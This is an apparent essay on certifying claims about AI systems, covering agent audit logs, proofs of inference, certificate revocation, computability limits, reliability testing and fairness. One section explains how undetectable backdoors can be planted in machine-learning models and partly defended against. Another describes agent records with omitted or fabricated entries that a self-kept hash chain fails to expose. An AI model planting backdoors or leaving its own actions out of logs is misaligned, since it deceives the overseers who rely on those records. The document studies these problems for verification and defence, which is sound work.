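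All ten certificates might depend on the same assumption, such as the accuracy of a certain database. If the database is inaccurate, all ten steps can fail together, and the union bound doesn't help because the 1% figures that go into it are wrong. If there is a 20% chance that the database is inaccurate, the guarantee falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Readers can spot the shared database if each certificate lists its assumptions, but not if they see only ten scores of 99%.

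The scopes also have to fit together. An email the agent sent on 2 March may rely on a grant that somebody approved on 27 February. If the certificate for the grant log covers only March, an auditor who combines it with the delivery log could report a violation that never happened.

Small errors can also grow as they pass through a system. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives a formula for how much change in its input a system can tolerate. Suppose the first of two steps tolerates input changes of up to 0.2 but may double them in its output, and the second tolerates changes of up to 0.3. A change of 0.2 in the original input could reach the second step as 0.4, which exceeds its limit. The combined system can therefore tolerate a change of only 0.3/2 = 0.15, less than either step tolerates alone. For longer chains, each step's limit is divided by the combined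 magnification of all the steps before it, and the smallest result is the limit for the whole chain. Koomullil has a machine-checked proof for two steps but not yet for longer chains.

Averaging the results of several certificates can hide a disqualifying result. In an example from Koomullil, a medical tool reports 95% support for recommending a drug to a patient whose kidneys are too weak for it. The tool had retrieved the drug's label, which contradicts one of the claims behind the recommendation. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for deciding whether anyone may use an AI system for a particular purpose. The rule has six requirements, including monitoring and a way to appeal, and a system that misses any one of them is not approved, however well it does on the others.

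Valid certificates can still fail to cover a danger that nobody specified. Koomullil tested a program that allowed an agent to act only if a Lean-checked proof showed that the action met stated conditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions in the test, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The other 33% got through because the conditions didn't exclude them.

### Proving where an output came from

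The agent in Zhao's example signs its log and links the entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later links. Whoever controls the log could still alter an entry and rebuild the chain undetected, unless someone outside the firm has kept a copy of a later hash.

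Even an untouched chain can't reveal an email that the agent never logged. In March the gateway shows an email from the agent's account that is missing from the signed log, although all the signatures are valid. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who made 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

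For a cryptographic proof of inference, the developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer can later prove that the model with those weights calculated a certain output from a certain input. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. Some of these proofs use the sum-check protocol from the theory of interactive proofs.

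Such a proof is useful to a customer who suspects a company charges for its best model but answers with a cheaper one. It would also help with statistical guarantees, which hold only for the tested version of a model. But if the model answers that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho, the proof shows only that the model computed that answer. Provenance, the record of where something came from, can support the truth of a claim only if there is a separate reason to think the source is reliable on the subject.

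### Who should sign?

The firm knows more about its emails than anyone else, but it also gains most from a favourable verdict. An outside auditor has less to gain, though one the firm pays may want to be hired again. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. It also records the concern that compulsory certification before release would favour large companies, which can afford it more easily than new ones.

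In September 2026 California adopted AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A registry could help customers avoid auditors with a conflict of interest, but customers would still have to read the certificates to see what they cover.

It makes sense for people to sign only the parts they can check. The gateway team could vouch for the delivery log, the server team for the grant log, and the auditor for the matching. If somebody later found an unrecorded email, it would be clear whose part had failed. For a safety case, somebody also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues call this person or organisation the risk owner.

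Jülich keeps responsibility separate from evidence. A certificate gives people grounds they can examine, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for the result. Nor does accepting responsibility supply missing grounds. If a firm promised to compensate anyone harmed by an unapproved email, it would have a good reason to check its emails carefully, but the promise wouldn't show whether tx-31 had a grant.

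### Expiry and revocation

The certificate for March describes a finished month, so updating the agent in April doesn't affect it. But a certificate that the agent will comply with P-7 in future should lapse when the firm changes the model, its tools or the policy. Later changes could also invalidate DeepMind's safety case. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to give models some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, and say the case should have specified what behaviour would make it invalid.

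Konrad and colleagues want every approval to name the events that would trigger its withdrawal and the person with the power to act. Setting the triggers in advance matters most when that person's employer profits from the approval, because the employer will find it harder to explain away a failure it has already agreed would count. Someone also has to watch for these events. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9% of the documents included a study designed to monitor the device after release.

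Anyone who disagrees with a certificate needs a way to challenge it. Jülich would have each certificate state who may ask for a new examination, which parts they may dispute, and how a successful challenge would change the verdict. Suppose the firm shows in June that the server's log for early March was incomplete after all. The missing entries may include a grant for tx-23, so the verdict changes from "contradicted" to "undetermined". A customer who cancelled a contract because of the first verdict would want to know, as would an auditor who used it in a report on the whole year. Each certificate therefore needs to list the other certificates it relies on, so that people can find everything a withdrawal affects.

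## Are there claims that no protocol could warrant?

The claim about the March emails had fixed dates and a written policy behind it. "This agent will never leak a confidential document" has no end date and no definition of a leak. It is an open-ended claim, meaning one with no fixed limit on the cases, time, evidence or standards that bear on it. People who say no protocol could warrant such a claim may mean any of three things.

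People who say that no protocol could warrant a claim may mean that no computer program could check claims of that kind, even with unlimited time and memory. A mathematical proof of this would be permanent. They may instead mean that no checker with realistic resources could do it, which usually depends on unproved assumptions about which calculations are hard. Or they may mean only that the evidence available now isn't enough, which can change as soon as somebody finds a missing record.

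The first meaning makes sense only for a whole family of claims. Any single true claim trivially has a sound checker, a program that accepts that claim and rejects everything else. This program is useless in practice because nobody could trust it without already knowing that the claim is true. But because it exists, a theorem about what programs can't check always concerns infinitely many claims.

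### Programs that never stop

If a program stops, running it to the end proves that it does. The record of the run is a certificate that another computer can check step by step. Every program that stops has such a record, so this way of checking is complete as well as sound.

Some programs that never stop also have short certificates. For example, a program that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches 0 will run forever, because its number only grows. Other programs are harder to certify, such as one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. This program runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate that it never stops would prove the conjecture.

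No sound checker can have certificates for every program that never stops. If one did, someone could find out whether any given program stops by running it on one computer while a second computer tried every possible certificate, starting with the shortest. Eventually, either the program would stop or the second computer would find a valid certificate. But Turing proved that no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

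His argument starts by supposing that a program H could always tell whether a program stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever, and if it wouldn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

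### Rice's theorem and Gödel's

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting every list correctly. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For sorting, any program P can be used to build a program Q that first runs P and then sorts its list. Q sorts every list if and only if P stops, so a method that always recognised sorting programs could also decide which programs stop.

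The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular program sorts every list. Customers can therefore require AI software to come with a proof and reject the rest, including some programs that are correct. Their checker is then sound but incomplete, which is usually what a customer wants.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a neural network that reads images of a fixed size, because the number of possible images is finite and a computer could in principle try them all. Limited resources rule this out in practice, since there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible black-and-white images of just 32 by 32 pixels. An AI agent with no limit on its running time or stored notes is closer to the programs that Rice considered.

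A slightly weaker form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the same argument. If a proof system proves only true statements about programs, and a program can check its proofs, then at least one program runs forever without the system being able to prove it. Otherwise, the system's proofs would be the certificates that can't all exist. Someone could add the missing statement as an axiom, but the enlarged system would still be unable to prove that some other program runs forever.

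A statement that one system can't prove is therefore provable in another, but this adds assumptions to the trusted base. Incompleteness also gives no reason to expect that a given useful claim will be unprovable in the system being used. Mathematicians have proved very difficult theorems in Lean, even though its logic is incomplete.

### Questioning two provers at once

A program may run for so long before stopping that nobody could check the record. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, proved that a verifier with modest computing power can still question two provers to check a claim that the program stops. The provers can't communicate during the questioning, but they share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that shared notes can't. If the program stops, they can pass the test with a probability as close to 100% as they like. If it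 never stops, their chance of passing is at most 50%, so their chance of passing twenty tests in a row is below one in a million.

RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can verify in finite time, and the standard example is whether a program stops. MIP\* is the class whose "yes" answers a verifier can check by questioning entangled provers. The theorem MIP\* = RE greatly extends the earlier single-prover result, IP = PSPACE. But it only gives a faster way to check claims that already had certificates, and it gives no way to check that a program never stops. It also assumes provers with unlimited computing power, so it can't be applied by questioning two chatbots separately. Its immediate consequences were in mathematics, where it refuted a long-standing conjecture about operator algebras.

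*MIPco=coRE* (2025) reaches the opposite result for a different mathematical model of entanglement, in which the verifier can check that a program never stops. This doesn't contradict the argument about certificates. A transcript of the verifier's conversation with the provers isn't a certificate, because provers who secretly communicated could produce the same transcript for a false claim. Honest provers would also have to answer questions that no program can answer, and nobody knows how to build such provers.

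### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The second meaning of "no protocol" matters more for current AI systems, because a checker could find some flaws only with an infeasible amount of computing. Obfuscated arguments cause the same difficulty in debates. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever trained a model control its answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

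They proved two main results. The first covers a bank that can only query the model. If digital signatures are secure, any classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient test can catch differing from the original on even one input. The second covers a bank that can inspect the whole model and its training data. For two simple kinds of model, no efficient test can tell a backdoored one from an honest one. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

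For these models, the second result rules out a useful certificate based on inspection alone. Suppose an efficient checker accepts 95% of honest models as free of backdoors. Since it can't distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, it must also accept about 95% of the backdoored ones. To reject nearly all backdoored models, it would have to reject nearly all honest ones too.

A hidden backdoor is less alarming if other people can do the same damage without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this is true of one of the 2022 backdoors, where an outsider without the secret key can find manipulations at least as strong. For a large class of deep networks, under conditions that include a fixed random first layer, they proved that even a test with unlimited computing power can't tell networks with their own backdoor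 from honest ones, beyond a small margin of error. This backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs in a practical time.

Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but nobody knows what they are. So the claim that a network has no such pairs is always false, and the bank cares instead about whether the company that trained it knows any. The finished network contains almost no evidence about that, and more computing power wouldn't help.

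The bank could instead ask the company to prove that it ran an agreed training procedure, including random choices that it did not control, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022. This takes considerably more computing than the training alone. It also doesn't help a customer who is paying for the company's expertise in deciding how to train the model, because there is no agreed procedure to check.

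### Removing what nobody can detect

Users can sometimes mitigate a backdoor without first checking for one, just as people wash their hands without checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some large number but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the program works modulo a million and someone wants 40 + 30. They pick a random number, say 500, and ask the program for 40 + 500 and 30 − 500. If the answers are 540 and 999,530, they ask for their sum and get 70.

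All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum about 99% of the time. The person never learns which inputs the program gets wrong. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to "40 + 30" would gain almost nothing, because the procedure never asks that question directly.

The trick depends on knowing that addition can be rearranged in this way. For machine learning, the 2024 proofs require the true answers to lie close to certain simple functions, such as a straight-line relationship between inputs and output. Nobody has shown that the right answers to the questions people ask chatbots have such a structure. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers defenders more generally and assumes the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger.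 With limited computing power, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the task from scratch, but it is impossible for kinds of model that can contain programs whose workings nobody can unscramble.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can only tamper with the labels on training examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for others to reconstruct. If the attacker's training procedure can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover detecting or removing a backdoor.

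### Failure rates too low to test

Some claims about the world can't be warranted even with plentiful computing power. No number of days without a leak can prove the claim "This agent will never leak a document," because a single later leak would refute it. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that past experience supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past, and that experience can't establish this resemblance without assuming it. Engineers therefore usually claim a very low failure rate instead of claiming that a failure will never happen.

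Aircraft designers aim for failure rates too low for testing to confirm. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, they would need three times as much testing without a failure, by the rule of three.

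Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common ones turn up first and the rest are increasingly rare. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing six bugs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the software would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months.

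Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 10% chance of another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the system had an even chance of running for another billion.

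Faster computers have relaxed this limit by letting engineers simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that confidence then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether each test is judged correctly. An AI company could have a chatbot answer a billion questions, but if the program that marks the answers misses one dangerous answer in a hundred, finding no dangerous answers would not show that every answer was safe.

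### What prior knowledge can add

Besides test results, engineers know how a system was designed, and they may have proved parts of it correct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to take account of this knowledge without making the conclusion too optimistic. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

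Suppose assessors can defend a 90% probability that a reactor's shutdown system has no fault that could ever make it fail. The system then passes 1,000 realistic tests. A fault that often caused failures would probably have shown up in the tests, and one that almost never causes them adds little risk. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 1,000 uses. Even then, the chance of failure on the next use is only about 1 in 25,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for someone with no prior belief. There is also at least a 90% chance that the system will never fail, which tests alone could not establish.

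This is a real improvement, but to get from the same 1,000 tests to one in a billion, the engineers would have to start about 99.9997% sure that the system was faultless. Nearly all the support for the claim would then come from that belief. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini looked at several possible justifications for such confidence and found all of them too weak. Even if a company's last eight products all met the standard, the chance that the next one will is only 9 in 10 if nothing else is known. Proofs apply only to a description of a product and its surroundings, and separate teams that write the same program tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs.

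In 2011 they argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and complained that others had wrongly credited them with a fixed number. A shutdown system can be a few lines of code, and engineers can examine every line. Nobody can examine a large language model that way or specify what it would mean for one to be faultless, so there would be no basis for a 90% prior belief that it is faultless. Claims of very low failure rates are therefore beyond any protocol only in the third sense, but for language models the necessary evidence may be unavailable for a long time.

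### First times and roads not taken

Some predictions concern events that have never happened, such as an AI system causing a global catastrophe. These events have no failure rate to measure, and a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster's 5% estimate was well calibrated. A well-tested theory can still warrant a claim about an unprecedented event. Before 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, yet engineers could calculate a spacecraft's path with great confidence because the laws of motion had passed many tests elsewhere. No comparable theory predicts how people and AI systems will behave in a new situation, so forecasts of AI catastrophe rest mainly on judgement. Parts of such a forecast may still be testable against existing evidence.

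Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that in a very large trial, 20% of untreated patients die and 8% of treated patients die. In every 100 patients, the drug might save 12 people and harm nobody, or it might save 20 and kill 8 who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities give the same death rates, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. No trial of this design can therefore distinguish the two possibilities, however many patients it includes.

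The trial still provides evidence about a patient who died untreated. Of the 20 deaths in every 100 untreated patients, the drug would have prevented between 12 and 20, so if she was a typical patient, she had a 60% to 100% chance of surviving with it. That could satisfy a civil court, which requires only "more likely than not", but it can't certify that she would have lived. Counterfactuals about software can be much easier to check, because someone can restore a stored program's settings and ask it a different question.

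### What a true report leaves out

Suppose a house buyer asks an AI to summarise a 40-page survey. The summary reads: "The roof was replaced in 2021. The boiler passed its last inspection. The surveyor found no damp." A checker matches each sentence to an exact quotation and confirms that the surveyor was right. But page 31 of the survey reports cracks in the rear wall, probably because the ground is sinking, and the summary doesn't mention them. Every sentence in the summary is certified, yet a buyer who relied on it could lose a great deal of money.

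Certificates for individual sentences can't support the claim "this summary omits nothing relevant", because an omission isn't a fault in any of the sentences. A narrower version is easy to check. If the surveyor marked three defects as urgent, a program can test whether the summary lists all three. This works because the survey supplies a complete list that the AI didn't write, as the mail gateway did for the March emails.

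However, the survey doesn't list everything that matters to the buyer. For example, the council may be planning a tram line past the front door, which one buyer would dislike for the noise and another would welcome. To certify that nothing relevant is missing, a checker would need a complete list of facts about the house, which doesn't exist, and a rule for which of them matter to this buyer. A search of named records can support the claim "we found nothing else in these records", but, as Jülich notes, completing the required checks doesn't rule out contrary evidence elsewhere.

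A second AI with an incentive to find omissions would probably notice page 31. If it found nothing, that would be some evidence of completeness, but it can only raise the omissions it knows about. The claim "nothing relevant was omitted" therefore usually lacks a warrant in the third sense. When nobody has settled what counts as relevant, more evidence won't warrant the claim.

### Can anyone certify that a policy is fair?

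"This policy is fair" is an evaluative claim, meaning it judges something as well as describing it. A checker can test it once somebody supplies a standard, but different standards can give different answers. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two towns, and 50 from the first and 20 from the second would repay. Assume for simplicity that the bank knows which applicants would repay and lends only to them, and to all of them.

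The policy meets the standard that everyone who would repay should get a loan. It fails the standard that both towns should have the same approval rate, since the rates are 50% and 20%. A program can verify either result from the bank's records, but it can't verify which standard is right. A certificate headed "fair" would hide that choice, since all that has been certified is that the policy meets one particular standard.

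Philosophers disagree about whether anything is lost in the change. Moral realists hold that some policies are fair or unfair whatever standards people adopt. On their view, the certificate replaces the claim people cared about with a different one, and standard S may be wrong. They can adapt G. E. Moore's 1903 argument about goodness. Someone can accept that the bank's policy meets standard S and still sensibly ask whether it is fair, which suggests that the two claims don't mean the same thing.

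Non-realists give several answers. Some think that a policy can be fair only relative to standards that a community accepts. On that view, nothing is lost if S is the community's own standard, and researchers can investigate whether it is, as they would any other fact about people. Others think that calling a policy fair mainly expresses approval of it. The certificate then leaves out the approval, which no checker could have certified anyway. A third group, including the philosopher J. L. Mackie, holds that all claims of objective fairness are false, and would say that the certificate leaves out only a mistaken claim.

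The realist has the most to worry about, because a true claim may be left without a certificate. Even under realism, though, some protocols can help. Records can refute a factual premise, such as the belief that applicants from both towns are equally likely to repay. Questioning can expose someone who applies standard S to one town and not the other. These methods can remove bad reasons for calling a policy fair, even if the remaining disagreement is about values and no record could settle it.

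Jülich's system would certify "serious corruption" by a published standard, and the institution that chose the standard would have to defend it. He adds that when no defensible way of breaking down a claim exists, the system should return "undetermined" instead of inventing one. This approach seems right for fairness too, because a bank's customers can dispute a stated rule about approval rates more easily than a bare verdict that the bank is fair.

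### Can every claim be narrowed until it fits?

A defender of certification could reply that these limits matter little, because any claim can be narrowed until it can be certified. "The agent never leaks documents" becomes "the agent's March emails complied with P-7", and "fair" becomes "meets standard S". The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) supports part of this reply. It argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state explicitly what it covers.

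A company can always narrow a claim until it can be certified, for example to "our system produced this sentence at 10:02", but that gives the customer almost no useful information. A narrowed claim is useful only if it can still guide the decision that somebody has to make.

Suppose a group of hospitals is considering an AI that reads heart tracings. The doctors would like to know that it will never miss a heart attack, but they can only get a certificate that it missed none of 300 heart attacks chosen at random from old records. If future patients resemble those in the records, its miss rate is probably no more than about 1%. The hospitals treat 2,000 heart attacks a year, so it might miss up to 20 of them.

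If the doctors currently miss 3%, or 60 a year, the narrow claim is enough to favour the AI. If they miss only 0.5%, or 10 a year, the same certificate doesn't show whether the AI would be better or worse, and the hospitals need a larger test. In either case, the decision also depends on the uncertified claim that future patients will resemble past ones.

A narrowed claim stops being useful when the part left out could reverse the decision and nobody has other evidence about it. This is most likely where a single failure would be unacceptable, as with the DNA synthesiser that refuses only the pathogens on a list. An adversary makes the problem worse, because they can learn from the published scope what the checker doesn't cover, such as emails without attachments.

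Changing the decision is sometimes easier than strengthening the claim. The hospitals could let the AI read tracings for a year while doctors continue to read them all. A mistake by the AI would then be much less likely to harm a patient, so a weaker certificate would be enough to start, and the year would provide evidence for a stronger one. Littlewood and Strigini proposed something similar for critical software in 2011. If nobody can show that a system meets a strict safety requirement, the public can accept a looser one, at least for the system's early years, or do without the system. They wanted people to make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating what the technical evidence shows.
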